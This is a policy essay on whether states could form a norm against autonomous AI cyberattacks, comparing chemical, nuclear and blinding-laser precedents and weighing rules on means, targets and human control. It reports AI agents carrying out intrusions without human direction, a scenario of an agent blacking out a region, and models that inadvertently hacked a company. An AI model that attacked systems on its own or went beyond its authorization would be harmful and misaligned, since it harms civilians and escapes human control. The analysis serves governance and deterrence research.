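# Can a norm against using autonomous cyberattack capabilities form and survive?

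## What a nonuse norm is and what it would forbid in cyberspace

A nonuse norm is a shared expectation among states that none of them should use a particular weapon or method, whether or not a treaty bans it. The usual example is the norm against chemical weapons, which states have largely avoided using in war. Some people hope a similar norm could restrain cyberattacks that AI systems plan and carry out without human direction. Others think the comparison fails, or that states could agree only on something narrower, such as a ban on attacking hospitals and power grids. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about wording. "A norm against autonomous cyberattacks" could mean any of several rules, and the same attack might break one and comply with another.

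### Norms, taboos, treaties and deterrence

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity, and most political scientists agree on this definition. The identity can be as broad as "state" or as narrow as "liberal state". A norm differs from a habit because people disapprove of whoever breaks it. Stigma is lasting disgrace that attaches to the weapon as well as to its user.

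A norm can exist while states are breaking it. Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how states justify breaking it. In the late 1990s the United States refused to support the treaty against anti-personnel land mines and kept using mines in South Korea, but American officials continued to explain why they had to, which they would not have needed to do if there were no norm.

A taboo is a norm so strong that leaders treat use as unthinkable or disgraceful rather than simply weighing its costs and benefits. The standard example is the taboo on first use of nuclear weapons. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) traces its history from 1945. Early on, few in Washington expected a taboo to form. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the world would accept nuclear use as soon as people could get hold of the weapons. Instead,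 a "bright line" emerged, the belief that any nuclear use, however small the bomb, would put everyone in a new and dangerous world. For Tannenwald, the taboo is this belief and not the years without nuclear war, which could have other causes.

A treaty is written law that binds the states that join it. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits the same thing as the norm against chemical weapons, but law and norms do not always match. The nuclear taboo developed without a general legal ban, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons that took effect in 2021.

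Deterrence doesn't require a sense of right and wrong. Two nuclear-armed rivals may hold back only because each expects the other to retaliate, and if one lost the means to do so, the other would no longer have a reason for restraint. Tannenwald argues that the nuclear taboo restrained the United States even when deterrence did not operate. Outside observers find it hard to tell a taboo from deterrence because the weapons go unused in both cases.

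Whether a state refrains from cyberattacks out of fear or because it has absorbed a norm matters in practice, since a victim can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. Hackers have many ways to frustrate attribution, the process of establishing who carried out an attack and persuading others of it. A state that refrains out of fear may therefore attack once it expects to get away with it, whereas one that has truly absorbed the norm would not.

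### How a norm takes hold

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a norm's life cycle in three stages. The first is emergence, when norm entrepreneurs (people, organizations or states that campaign for a new norm) try to persuade governments. Finnemore and Sikkink find it hard to explain many of these campaigners' motives without empathy, altruism or belief in a cause. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, helped found what became the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues then had to persuade military commanders not to treat captured medics as spoils of war. Campaigners also need an organization to work from, and they usually need to get the norm into specific international rules, which define what counts as a violation.

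A norm reaches a tipping point when enough states adopt it, which rarely happens before about a third of them have done so. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is "critical" if the norm can't achieve its aim without that state. Britain and France were critical to the land mine ban because both produced land mines. Some sixty states supported the ban in May 1997, and about twice as many had signed it by December.

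In the cascade that follows the tipping point, states adopt the norm quickly, often without pressure at home. They are motivated more by standing than by conviction. They want legitimacy and a place among their peers, and their leaders want others to think well of them. Governments that have already adopted the norm, along with international organizations and campaign networks, praise states that comply and censure or sanction those that do not. Women's suffrage shows how adoption speeds up. Twenty states adopted it in the eighty-two years between the Seneca Falls Conference of 1848 and 1930, and some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years.

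Internalization is the last stage, and many norms never reach it. Soldiers, lawyers and officials learn the rule in their professional training, and repetition makes compliance nearly automatic.

Evidence that a state has internalized a norm is hard to collect, because much of it is the absence of debate. Officials no longer argue, for example, about whether to give medics immunity in war. By the same logic, the excuses that reveal a young norm also suggest that the state making them has not fully absorbed it. Tannenwald also looks for more tangible evidence, such as agreements that limit a government's options and armed forces that give up the weapon and build alternatives, as the US Army and Marines did with nuclear arms. Speeches are weaker evidence. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, warn of "norm signalling", in which governments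 endorse a rule for their reputation or a seat in the discussion without changing their behavior.

For autonomous cyberattacks, the critical states would be those able to build and run the best attack systems. If a hundred states with no serious hacking forces adopted a norm, it could pass well beyond the one-third mark without reducing the threat.

### From assistants to agents

According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink review, clear and specific norms tend to do better than vague ones, so anyone campaigning against autonomous cyberattacks would have to define where autonomy begins. An offensive autonomous cyber capability is an AI system that can plan and carry out a cyberattack through several stages without a person directing each step. Automated attacks without this planning ability are not new. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around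 2009, spread and struck without live control, but its makers had chosen its target and its moves beforehand.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) rates autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. At level 0, the hacker works without tools. At level 2, an AI suggests a line of attack or writes some code, and the human carries it out. PentestGPT, an assistant for security testers, works this way. Level 4 is roughly a team of specialized agents whose choices a human supervises. At level 5, the AI handles every task in all conditions without a human.

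Mundane errors long kept systems off the top of the scale. The International AI Safety Report 2026 described agents that issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an operation, or could not recover from simple errors (as reported in TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*). That finding was out of date within the year. In November 2026, Google reported an operation with no human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, though the system specialized narrowly in turning newly published software patches into attacks (as reported in Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

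An agent can work entirely alone and still be only a modest threat. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, considers capability as well as autonomy. Its paper *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, uses that name for systems that operate across the full attack lifecycle without meaningful human direction, at a level comparable to top criminal groups or state-affiliated hackers. The companion article in Just Security, *When AI Runs the Operations*, sets the minimum at operations that now require roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months, and at least a million dollars. Its example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people.

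This threshold is more useful to a strategist than as the basis for a norm, because it depends on how much human labor the AI replaces, which a victim cannot see. Investigators may learn what the intruder took and how fast it moved, but not how many people the attacker would otherwise have hired. A lower threshold, covering any AI system that runs a multi-stage attack without step-by-step direction, would avoid this guesswork. But it would also cover crude criminal tools that no foreign ministry would think worth creating a taboo against.

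### Spying, disruption and destruction

Cyber operations also differ in what they do to the victim, and a norm might cover only some of them. Espionage, such as the personnel office breach, copies information and, if it goes well, leaves everything running. Disruption stops a system temporarily, as when criminals lock a hospital out of its records or an intruder switches off electricity that engineers can restore. Destruction permanently ruins data or equipment, as Stuxnet did to the centrifuges.

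States that can spy through computers generally do, and they seldom treat their own spying as wrong. If the norm prohibited espionage, the states whose support is critical would therefore have to give up the most.

Leaving espionage out of the norm creates a different difficulty, because a break-in for spying looks the same as one for sabotage. An agent that has reached a utility's control systems to copy their settings has already done most of what it would need to do to shut them down, and the utility cannot be sure which kind of agent it has found until the final commands go out. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small AI models that an attacker leaves on a compromised system to make decisions on the spot. Such an implant might need only a new instruction to switch from reading files to destroying them.

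### Three kinds of rule and one blackout

Suppose an officer in a military cyber unit orders an AI agent to cut the power in one region of a rival country. With no further human approval, the agent finds an unpatched server at the regional utility, steals an engineer's password, moves over several days from the office network to the machines that control the substations, and opens the breakers. Two million people lose electricity for a day.

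A means rule forbids a kind of weapon or method, whatever the target. Under a means rule against autonomous attack agents, the unit broke the rule by sending the agent, and would have broken it just the same by sending it against a military radar station. If the unit's own hackers had typed every command, the rule would not apply. The nuclear taboo has this form. Tannenwald recounts a long contest between the traditional military argument, that technology is neutral and only the way people use it is right or wrong, and the view that any use of nuclear weapons is off limits, which prevailed. One explanation is that a flat prohibition offers the clearest line to agree on, but Tannenwald insists that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as bombs got smaller.

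A target rule forbids attacks on certain things, whatever the method. The blackout would violate a rule protecting critical infrastructure, the systems civilian life depends on, such as power grids, water, hospitals and banking. It would violate the rule even if human hackers had caused it. The same rule would have allowed the agent to attack the radar station. The rule is harder to apply when a grid that supplies homes also supplies an air base, because the attacker can claim that the air base was the real target.

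A human-control rule allows the capability but requires a person to authorize or supervise its use. Whether the unit broke the rule depends on what a person must approve. If authorizing the goal is enough, the unit complied, because an officer did that, but the rule prevented very little. The unit broke the rule if a person must also approve the step that opens the breakers. The argument for this stricter version is that it could help limit escalation. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, warns that automating an entire attack would undermine people's ability to de-escalate. An officer who had to confirm the blackout would at least have had a chance to call it off. Designers of attack systems, however, have been moving away from human approval. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) compared 47 offensive systems with 35 defensive ones and found that the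 offensive systems tended to be highly autonomous and largely operated without human approval, while the defensive ones more often kept a person at a checkpoint.

Small changes to the story pull the rules apart. The last column assumes the strict version of human control.

| What happens | Means rule | Target rule | Human-control rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent blacks out the region on one general order | Violation | Violation | Violation |
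| Human hackers black out the region by hand | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| The agent does it, and an officer approves the final step | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| The agent disables a military radar station on one general order | Violation | No violation | Violation |
| The agent copies the utility's network plans and leaves | Violation, unless the rule exempts espionage | No violation, unless a break-in counts as an attack | Depends on whether spying needs approval |

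The rules also require different kinds of proof. All of them require attribution. An effect such as a blackout is easy to observe, but to show a breach of the means rule, investigators would also have to establish that an AI system, not a team of people, ran the operation. For the human-control rule, they would need to know what happened inside the attacker's chain of command, which the attacker could misrepresent.

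### Three views

On one view, campaigners and governments can build a taboo against autonomous cyberattacks that bans and stigmatizes the method itself, whatever the target, as with chemical weapons. The opposite view is that no such taboo will form, because the capability is too useful to give up and too easy to hide. A middle view favors rules on targets and human control instead of a ban. An IAPS article in Just Security takes this position, arguing that a blanket prohibition is unlikely to succeed because the strategic incentives are so strong.

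Sweijs and Romansky name three conditions that help a norm spread, and most of the disagreement is about these conditions. The first is adoptability, meaning that key states can accept the norm given their interests and values. Views differ here on whether states gave up chemical weapons out of revulsion or because gas was of little value to them, and on whether a software attack can provoke similar revulsion.

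A norm is verifiable if others can check compliance. Attackers have deniability when they can dispute responsibility without being plainly disbelieved. They often gain it by working through proxies, meaning criminals, contractors or activists who act for a state or with its tolerance. The optimists' argument requires investigators to overcome this deniability often enough that their accusations are believed.

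Enforceability concerns what happens to violators. States already have rules on hacking one another, so there is a record of whether such rules change behavior. Some past weapons norms were also repeatedly violated, and some of those violations were denied. Timing matters too, because a norm that arrives after attackers have started using these systems must persuade them to stop, rather than only keep the practice from starting. The three views make quite different assumptions about how many attackers already use them.

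## The case that a taboo can be built

People who think a taboo can form point first to officials' poor record of predicting past ones. Admiral Radford, for example, failed to foresee the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Since a taboo formed around a weapon that powerful, the usefulness of autonomous cyberattacks doesn't by itself rule one out.

The political scientist Łukasz Antoni Król compares digital weapons directly with chemical weapons in *Look Toward Norms, Not Treaties, to Regulate Digital Weapons*, an essay from about 2019. He first argues that treaties would not work. A missile still deters when an enemy's satellites can see it, but a digital weapon works only while it stays hidden, because the target would patch the flaw as soon as it learned of it. Inspectors would have nothing to count, and courts would want a standard of proof that investigators can rarely meet. A norm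 requires less proof, because governments can condemn and isolate a culprit on evidence that is "fair, though not perfect".

Król wants states to condemn any cyberattack that causes physical damage and civilian casualties, such as one on a power grid or a hospital. They could class it as a war crime and respond with force, as the United States did in Syria in 2017 after a chemical attack. If an attack came from a country's internet addresses, its government would have to help find the attackers or face isolation, perhaps including a temporary cutoff from the global internet.

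He expects states to accept this out of self-interest. He argues that the long-term benefits of a reliable internet "outshine the advantages of a successful cyber attack", and that the politicians and professionals who would make the decision depend on it more than most. Autonomy arguably strengthens his argument, since software that chooses its own path can spread back to the country that released it. NotPetya, the self-spreading malware that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in 2017, also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft.

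Król's norm is a target rule with a casualty threshold, though, so an AI agent that emptied a bank would not break it. One of his examples is also evidence both for and against his case. Several governments punished Russia after the Novichok poisoning in Britain in 2018, but the poisoning violated the chemical weapons taboo he wants to copy.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists have come closer to a rule against autonomous cyberattack itself. In March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. One of its five red lines is that AI systems must not be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The others concern self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons of mass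 destruction, and deception.

The signatories listed in IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, also signed, as did the chief executive of the Chinese AI developer Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which created TikTok. No government signed, but the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and IDAIS says the officials were enthusiastic.

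The Beijing line is stricter than a nonuse norm because it limits what AI systems can do. A military would cross it by building an attack agent, even if it never used the agent. The signatories want developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the line. Governments would register the largest models and training runs, and countries that failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

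That strictness is now a problem because the line concerns ability, and the ability is here or very near. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and in November Google described an intrusion that ran with no human in the loop. Under a line based on ability, it doesn't matter whether either incident caused "serious financial losses". A taboo on use could still form, as the nuclear taboo did after the bomb existed, but it would need different wording.

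At their 2026 meeting in London, the scientists shifted to calling on states to treat the proliferation of AI-enabled cyberattack capabilities as a common threat and to coordinate against it, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They warned that people with minimal technical skill would have some state-level attack capabilities within a year. States might accept this request more readily than the Beijing line because it is about keeping the capability from others. But a government could cooperate fully on proliferation and still keep using its own attack agents.

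A larger campaign has been vaguer on cyberattacks. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its organizers count more than 300 prominent signatories and more than 90 organizations. The signatories include Anthropic's chief information security officer, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. They ask governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. No such agreement was in place in early December 2026.

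The call itself does not mention cyberattacks, but the answers to common questions on the campaign's website do. The organizers have updated those answers since the launch. One possible line there would prohibit the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", including agents that can carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure. The organizers say they endorse no specific line. Because this one covers only "uncontrolled" release, an intelligence service that kept close control of its agent could argue that the prohibition did not apply.

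The organizers' best evidence of momentum is that participants at every one of their workshops raised offensive cyber capabilities, unprompted, as a candidate for a red line. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favor them already. The organizers also report talks with diplomats from more than twenty countries, but this is far short of adoption by a third of states, which a tipping point usually requires.

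### Restraint before deployment

If a norm forms slowly and the technology moves fast, campaigners need to start early. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues for doing so, though its subject is nuclear and biological weapons. Anticipatory arms control means seeking restraint before militaries adopt a technology or it takes forms that governments would struggle to restrict. Once a company releases a capability, or planners build it into their systems, "the space for restraint narrows considerably".

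Shaw and colleagues start with AI companies because the most consequential AI capabilities tend to emerge in private laboratories before regulators understand them. Treaties have also traditionally limited things that states could define, count and monitor, whereas AI matters mostly through its effects on other systems. Shaw and colleagues therefore want developers, governments and weapons experts in one standing forum. They held a first meeting in April 2026 at Asilomar, California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. More than a hundred people took part, and the organizers afterwards released seven principles. The closest to a rule on cyberattacks is that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

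Shaw and colleagues acknowledge the obstacles. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and negotiators at that year's review of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft. Restraint is also harder when military and civilian applications are difficult to tell apart, and Shaw and colleagues concede that AI has this problem "in spades". Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject the project outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They note that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are spending so heavily on it.

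### The blinding-laser precedent

Governments have banned a weapon before it was widely used in war at least once in recent decades. In October 1995, in Vienna, they adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that prohibits parties from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. At the time, the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser, and a Chinese state firm was marketing a portable one, the ZM-87. No army had used blinding lasers widely, and they have not become a regular weapon since.

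Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross led the campaign against blinding laser weapons. Anyone could picture the injury, which is instant and incurable, and soldiers on every side could imagine it happening to them. The campaign's case also fitted an old principle of the laws of war, that weapons should not cause more suffering than is needed to take a soldier out of the fight.

Armies gave up little, because they had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy soldier and kept the lasers they valued most, such as range finders and target designators. The protocol bans only lasers designed to blind, so blinding someone by accident with a range finder doesn't violate it. The United States had opposed a ban, but the Pentagon reversed its position in 1995 and cancelled the rifle-mounted system. The protocol has no inspections, and perhaps it needed none, because large numbers of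 soldiers with burned retinas would be hard to explain away.

Autonomous cyberattacks lack much of this. They cause no distinctive injury, since a hospital that loses its records suffers the same harm whether an AI or a person broke in. A state would sacrifice far more by giving them up than it did by giving up blinding lasers, because an attack agent can replace a team of skilled hackers. No major cyber power has made a reversal like the Pentagon's. The timing is also worse, but the attackers Google described in November were Russian-speaking hackers, not an army, so a norm against military use might still form early.

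A similar definition by purpose could cover agents that someone built or configured to attack, and leave out general-purpose models. But configuring a model to attack takes little work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, as "a direct result" of its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Turning a coding model into an attack agent may take only some extra software and a set of instructions, while a range finder can't be made into a blinding weapon without an engineering program, which leaves traces.

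The laser protocol is therefore good evidence that states can act early, but weaker evidence that they will do so when they badly want the weapon.

### Companies as gatekeepers

A handful of companies currently build the most capable models and decide who may use them, which gives the optimists an advantage that the campaigners of 1995 lacked. Norm entrepreneurs normally have to persuade governments before anything changes, but these companies can refuse access on their own.

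Anthropic did something close to this on April 7, 2026. It announced that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in widely used software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did.

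Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said it hoped to "spur institutions toward operating norms" suited to cheap and powerful hacking models. These norms cover scanning, disclosure and patching, and Anthropic was not asking any state to give up cyberattacks.

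Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic as urging its rivals toward an unprecedented regime of AI arms control. There are also signs that OpenAI is imitating Anthropic's restraint. When OpenAI judged in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, it initially kept the strongest of those abilities for trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. A competitor copying a costly restriction is roughly how a norm would start. As the headline suggests, though, both companies were about to go public, and their restraint will have to survive pressure from investors who want growth.

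The clearest case of withholding came on December 5, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They told the US government first. They have restricted access to the findings, are keeping their methods secret, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

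In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use. The two decisions suggest a working rule of publishing attacks unless doing so would expose the public. Security researchers have long followed a similar rule by giving vendors time to fix a flaw before disclosing it, so this one could spread easily within the profession.

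The companies' discretion may do less to build a norm between governments. Washington learned of the weaknesses before anyone else, and the National Security Agency breaks codes as well as protecting them. Beijing or Moscow could easily see that discretion as a way of secretly supplying a rival with weapons. Henry Dunant's Red Cross could ask every army to spare its medics because it belonged to none of them, and rival governments may not see the companies as similarly independent.

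The obvious objection is that a company's restraint binds only that company. Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, calls Glasswing "a gate for now" and doubts that it will hold. The NSA kept its hacking tools in classified compartments, but they leaked in 2017. Other people then built them into WannaCry and NotPetya, which crippled hospitals and shipping companies. Even without a leak, rivals could match Mythos Preview. Krishnan cites an Anthropic estimate that others would do so within six to 18 months of April 2026, and in June the company expected many rivals to do so within six to 12 months. Both windows had opened by early December.

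A state with its own AI program never needed Anthropic's permission. Anyone running an open-weight model doesn't need it either, because the maker cannot monitor or revoke the model, and such models trail the best closed ones by only months. The two companies acknowledged this in December, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs". Some open-weight developers are at least taking part in the discussion. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has signed the *Global Call*, but its signature does not commit it to any particular limit on hacking ability.

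Optimists can accept nearly all of this and still value the access restrictions for the delay they create. A taboo does not require a weapon to be scarce. Any country with a chemical industry could make poison gas, and most choose not to. The delay will help a taboo form only if governments use it to reach some agreement, and so far the time gained through Glasswing has gone into patching software.

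### A draft treaty rule and its score

In October 2026, Nayak, Malik and colleagues offered campaigners draft treaty wording in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within a state's authorization, picks its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions without live human approval. Under their wording, a state that authorized such a weapon would be responsible for the harm the weapon did within the terms of that authorization, even if no human chose the target.

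The state could escape responsibility only by proving both that the system had scored above a threshold for human control when it was deployed and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. Because the rule covers only harm within the authorization, this defense is very narrow and works only where the programmed limits were tighter than the authorization.

The score is a weighted average of five ratings, each from 0 to 1.

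| Rating | Weight | Earns 0 if | Earns 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | Nobody documented the system's behavior before deployment | The state has studied its behavior across all intended conditions |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The state cannot tell what it will target | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | There is no way to abort | An operator can abort at any moment |
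| Time | 0.10 | Actions are irreversible as soon as anyone sees them | The state has hours or more to react |
| Audit | 0.10 | No log survives | An outside body can review every action |

The threshold rises with the chance that the target is civilian. The system must score at least 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − 1/*R*), where *p* is that chance for the target most likely to be civilian and *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. Nayak and colleagues set *R* at 15, so a target with an 85 percent chance of being civilian requires a score of 0.875, and a purely civilian one requires 0.98.

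They scored eleven past operations. Volt Typhoon, China's long-running intrusion into American infrastructure, scored highest at 0.66, and NotPetya got 0.23. Only an imaginary defensive system with a kill switch and regular legislative review did well, at 0.91.

Nayak and colleagues call the weights and the threshold settings illustrative, and no court has adopted an *R* of 15. They show that none of the eleven operations would pass even if these numbers were changed within reason. A more serious problem is that the formula uses the ratio of military advantage to harm to set the required level of override, although how much an attack is worth and how easily an operator can stop it are separate matters. The formula would also pass a perfectly controlled attack on a hospital, which would score 1.0 and clear the 0.98 bar, even though the laws of war forbid deliberately attacking a functioning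 hospital no matter how well the attacker can control the attack. Nayak and colleagues caution that a passing score does not certify that an attack is lawful, yet their draft makes that score half of a state's defense.

The choice of cases is also shaky. The paper leaves out the SolarWinds breach because humans directed it, but includes Volt Typhoon, whose intruders also typed their commands by hand, as far as public reporting shows. When three separate instances of a language model rated the same cases, the imaginary system scored only 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold it was designed to clear. The raters agreed closely that every real operation fell below it too. It is unclear whether any usable system could pass.

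Even with a better formula, this would be a liability rule, not a ban. A rich state could treat compensation as a running cost, which is the kind of calculation a taboo is supposed to prevent. A companion proposal would require a state to get its legislature's approval before deploying systems that might strike civilian targets, so it would still allow deployment if the legislature approved.

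## The case that no taboo will form

Pessimists study the same past weapons as the optimists but draw the opposite lesson. The most systematic of them is Brian Mazanec, a US government defense analyst. His doctoral dissertation, *Norm Wars* (2014), develops a theory of when states accept limits on new weapons. He restated the theory in a 2015 book and in an article from the same year, *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable*. The article responds to two strategists, James Forsyth and Billy Pope, who had argued that great powers "will have no choice but to cooperate" on rules for cyberspace.

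### Mazanec's theory of norms for new weapons

Mazanec studies three cases: chemical and biological weapons, strategic bombing, and nuclear weapons. He chose them because they once posed problems that cyberweapons pose now. Victims of a chemical or biological attack may not know who attacked them. Bombers put whole civilian populations at risk, were hard to defend against, and used technology that also had peaceful uses. Nuclear weapons were developed in secret programs and could harm people far from the target.

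He concludes from these cases that powerful states accept a limit mainly when they think it serves them. Mazanec's *Bad News*, a short piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites the first Hague peace conference, in 1899. Russia wanted to ban both gas and bombing from the air because it had mastered neither. Britain opposed a ban on bombing because bombing could make up for its small army. The delegates banned gas indefinitely but aerial bombing for only five years, and neither restraint survived once the powers had a use for the weapon. Britain and Germany both used gas in the First World War, and all sides bombed cities in the Second.

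Judging by their doctrine and behavior, Mazanec thought the leading cyber powers (China, Russia and the United States) each expected to gain more from cyberattacks than from giving them up. Russia had promoted a total ban at the UN, but it was also the suspected source of attacks that knocked out Estonian and Georgian websites in 2007 and 2008. Russia may have wanted a ban broad enough to cover foreign "propaganda", or it may have been copying the Soviet Union, which backed the treaty against biological weapons while secretly building them.

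The United States came closest to leading on a norm, because it seemed to avoid civilian targets. Four of the six major attacks that Mazanec reviewed hit civilian targets, and the suspects were Russia and Iran. The other two hit Syrian air defenses and Iran's centrifuges, and the suspects were Israel and the United States.

He also lists six secondary conditions that help a norm emerge.

| Condition | Mazanec's verdict on cyberattack in 2015 |
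|---|---|
| Campaigners can graft the norm onto an existing one | Poor. Cyberweapons resemble no other weapon closely, though the laws of war on protecting civilians offer a start |
| States adopt the norm before the weapon is fully capable or widespread | Too late. One count found 16 significant attacks from 2006 to 2013 |
| Industry and others inflate the threat | Mixed. Talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" raised interest, but experts disagreed sharply about the danger |
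| People believe that no defense exists | Favorable, but any resulting norm would be fragile |
| One state dominates the weapon | Absent. Several states had advanced capabilities |
| The weapon spreads slowly | Unlikely. Entry was cheap and the technology had many other uses |

The belief that no defense exists makes governments want a norm, but it also makes them keep the weapon so that they can retaliate in kind. If someone then breaks the norm, the public may demand such retaliation. Mazanec notes that many observers saw Iran's 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco as a response to Stuxnet.

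He concluded that a norm against cyberattack would struggle to emerge and might never reach a cascade. He doubted that states would internalize the norm even after a cascade, because secrecy would shield them from pressure to conform. He thought narrow norms had the best chance, particularly those that apply the existing laws of war. In *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a reviewer of his book *The Evolution of Cyber Warfare* was gloomier about norms in general, writing that the most common one in war "seems to be expediency".

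### What AI and events have changed since 2015

The timing has changed most. In 2015 it was too late to act before cyberattacks began, but autonomous ones did not yet exist, so campaigners had a second chance, though a short one. Just Security cites tests by the security firm Irregular in which leading models scored near zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 percent by late fall. Google's report of a fully automated intrusion followed a year later.

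Self-interest, the main condition, looks less favorable to a norm than it did. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the US promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defense and disruption, SecurityWeek reported. In October, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) described documents showing that the US Army wants autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. The program, ECHOTRIBBLE, is at an early stage and focuses mainly on offensive missions, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). An agent would move between devices in a foreign network, like a computer worm, until it found its target and disabled or deleted it.

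Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that month that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). A government could maintain such oversight to comply with a human-control rule and still build every agent that a means rule would forbid.

Mazanec contrasts cyberspace with the years after 1945, when the United States alone had nuclear weapons and could set a precedent of restraint. In April 2026, Mythos Preview gave a company, Anthropic, an unusual lead. Dodge and Hochberg describe the model's offensive capability as beyond what nation-states can achieve. But Anthropic expected its lead to be far shorter than the four-year American nuclear monopoly, and a company's restraint sets no precedent for armies.

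Mythos Preview also strengthened the belief that defense is hopeless by finding thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that was 27 years old. That belief may not last, since Project Glasswing used the same model for defense.

Two developments have strengthened the optimists' case. Mazanec wrote in 2015 that no cyberattack had killed anyone. Ten years later, a London hospital trust found that a ransomware attack on its blood-testing provider had contributed to a patient's death, which makes it harder to dismiss the danger as hype. Campaigners also have more international agreement to build a norm on. According to Fischerkeller's *A Cyber Persistence Way to Norms* (2022), all UN members now accept that international law applies in cyberspace, and UN negotiations have produced eleven proposed norms, including one against intentionally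 damaging critical infrastructure. In his article, Mazanec had seen no broad consensus except perhaps an emerging one on the laws of war, and states have moved faster than he expected, at least on paper.

### The trouble with self-interest

Poison gas fits Mazanec's theory poorly, even though it is one of his cases. By 1918 it would have failed his conditions on timing, dominance and spread, because the major armies had already used it on a huge scale, no single state controlled it, and ordinary chemical plants could make it cheaply. Yet seven years later governments agreed in the Geneva Protocol to ban its use in war, and most have kept to the ban.

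Mazanec can reply that restraint happened to suit the states that showed it. But if he infers a state's interests from whether it adopts or breaks a norm, no evidence could count against his theory. To avoid this circularity, he has to measure interests beforehand, which he does from doctrine, spending and past behavior. By that measure, the powers that stockpiled gas in the 1930s should have used it against each other in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation may explain why they didn't, but nobody could have predicted their restraint from the size of their stockpiles.

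Norms can also change interests. *Normative Restraints on Cyber Conflict* (Nye, 2022) borrows its definition of a norm from *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Finnemore and Hollis, 2016) and adds that norms help create new roles as well as constrain existing ones. A government that wants to be seen as responsible has an interest in restraint that a purely military calculation leaves out. Admiral Radford made such a calculation about nuclear weapons in 1956 and misjudged the politics.

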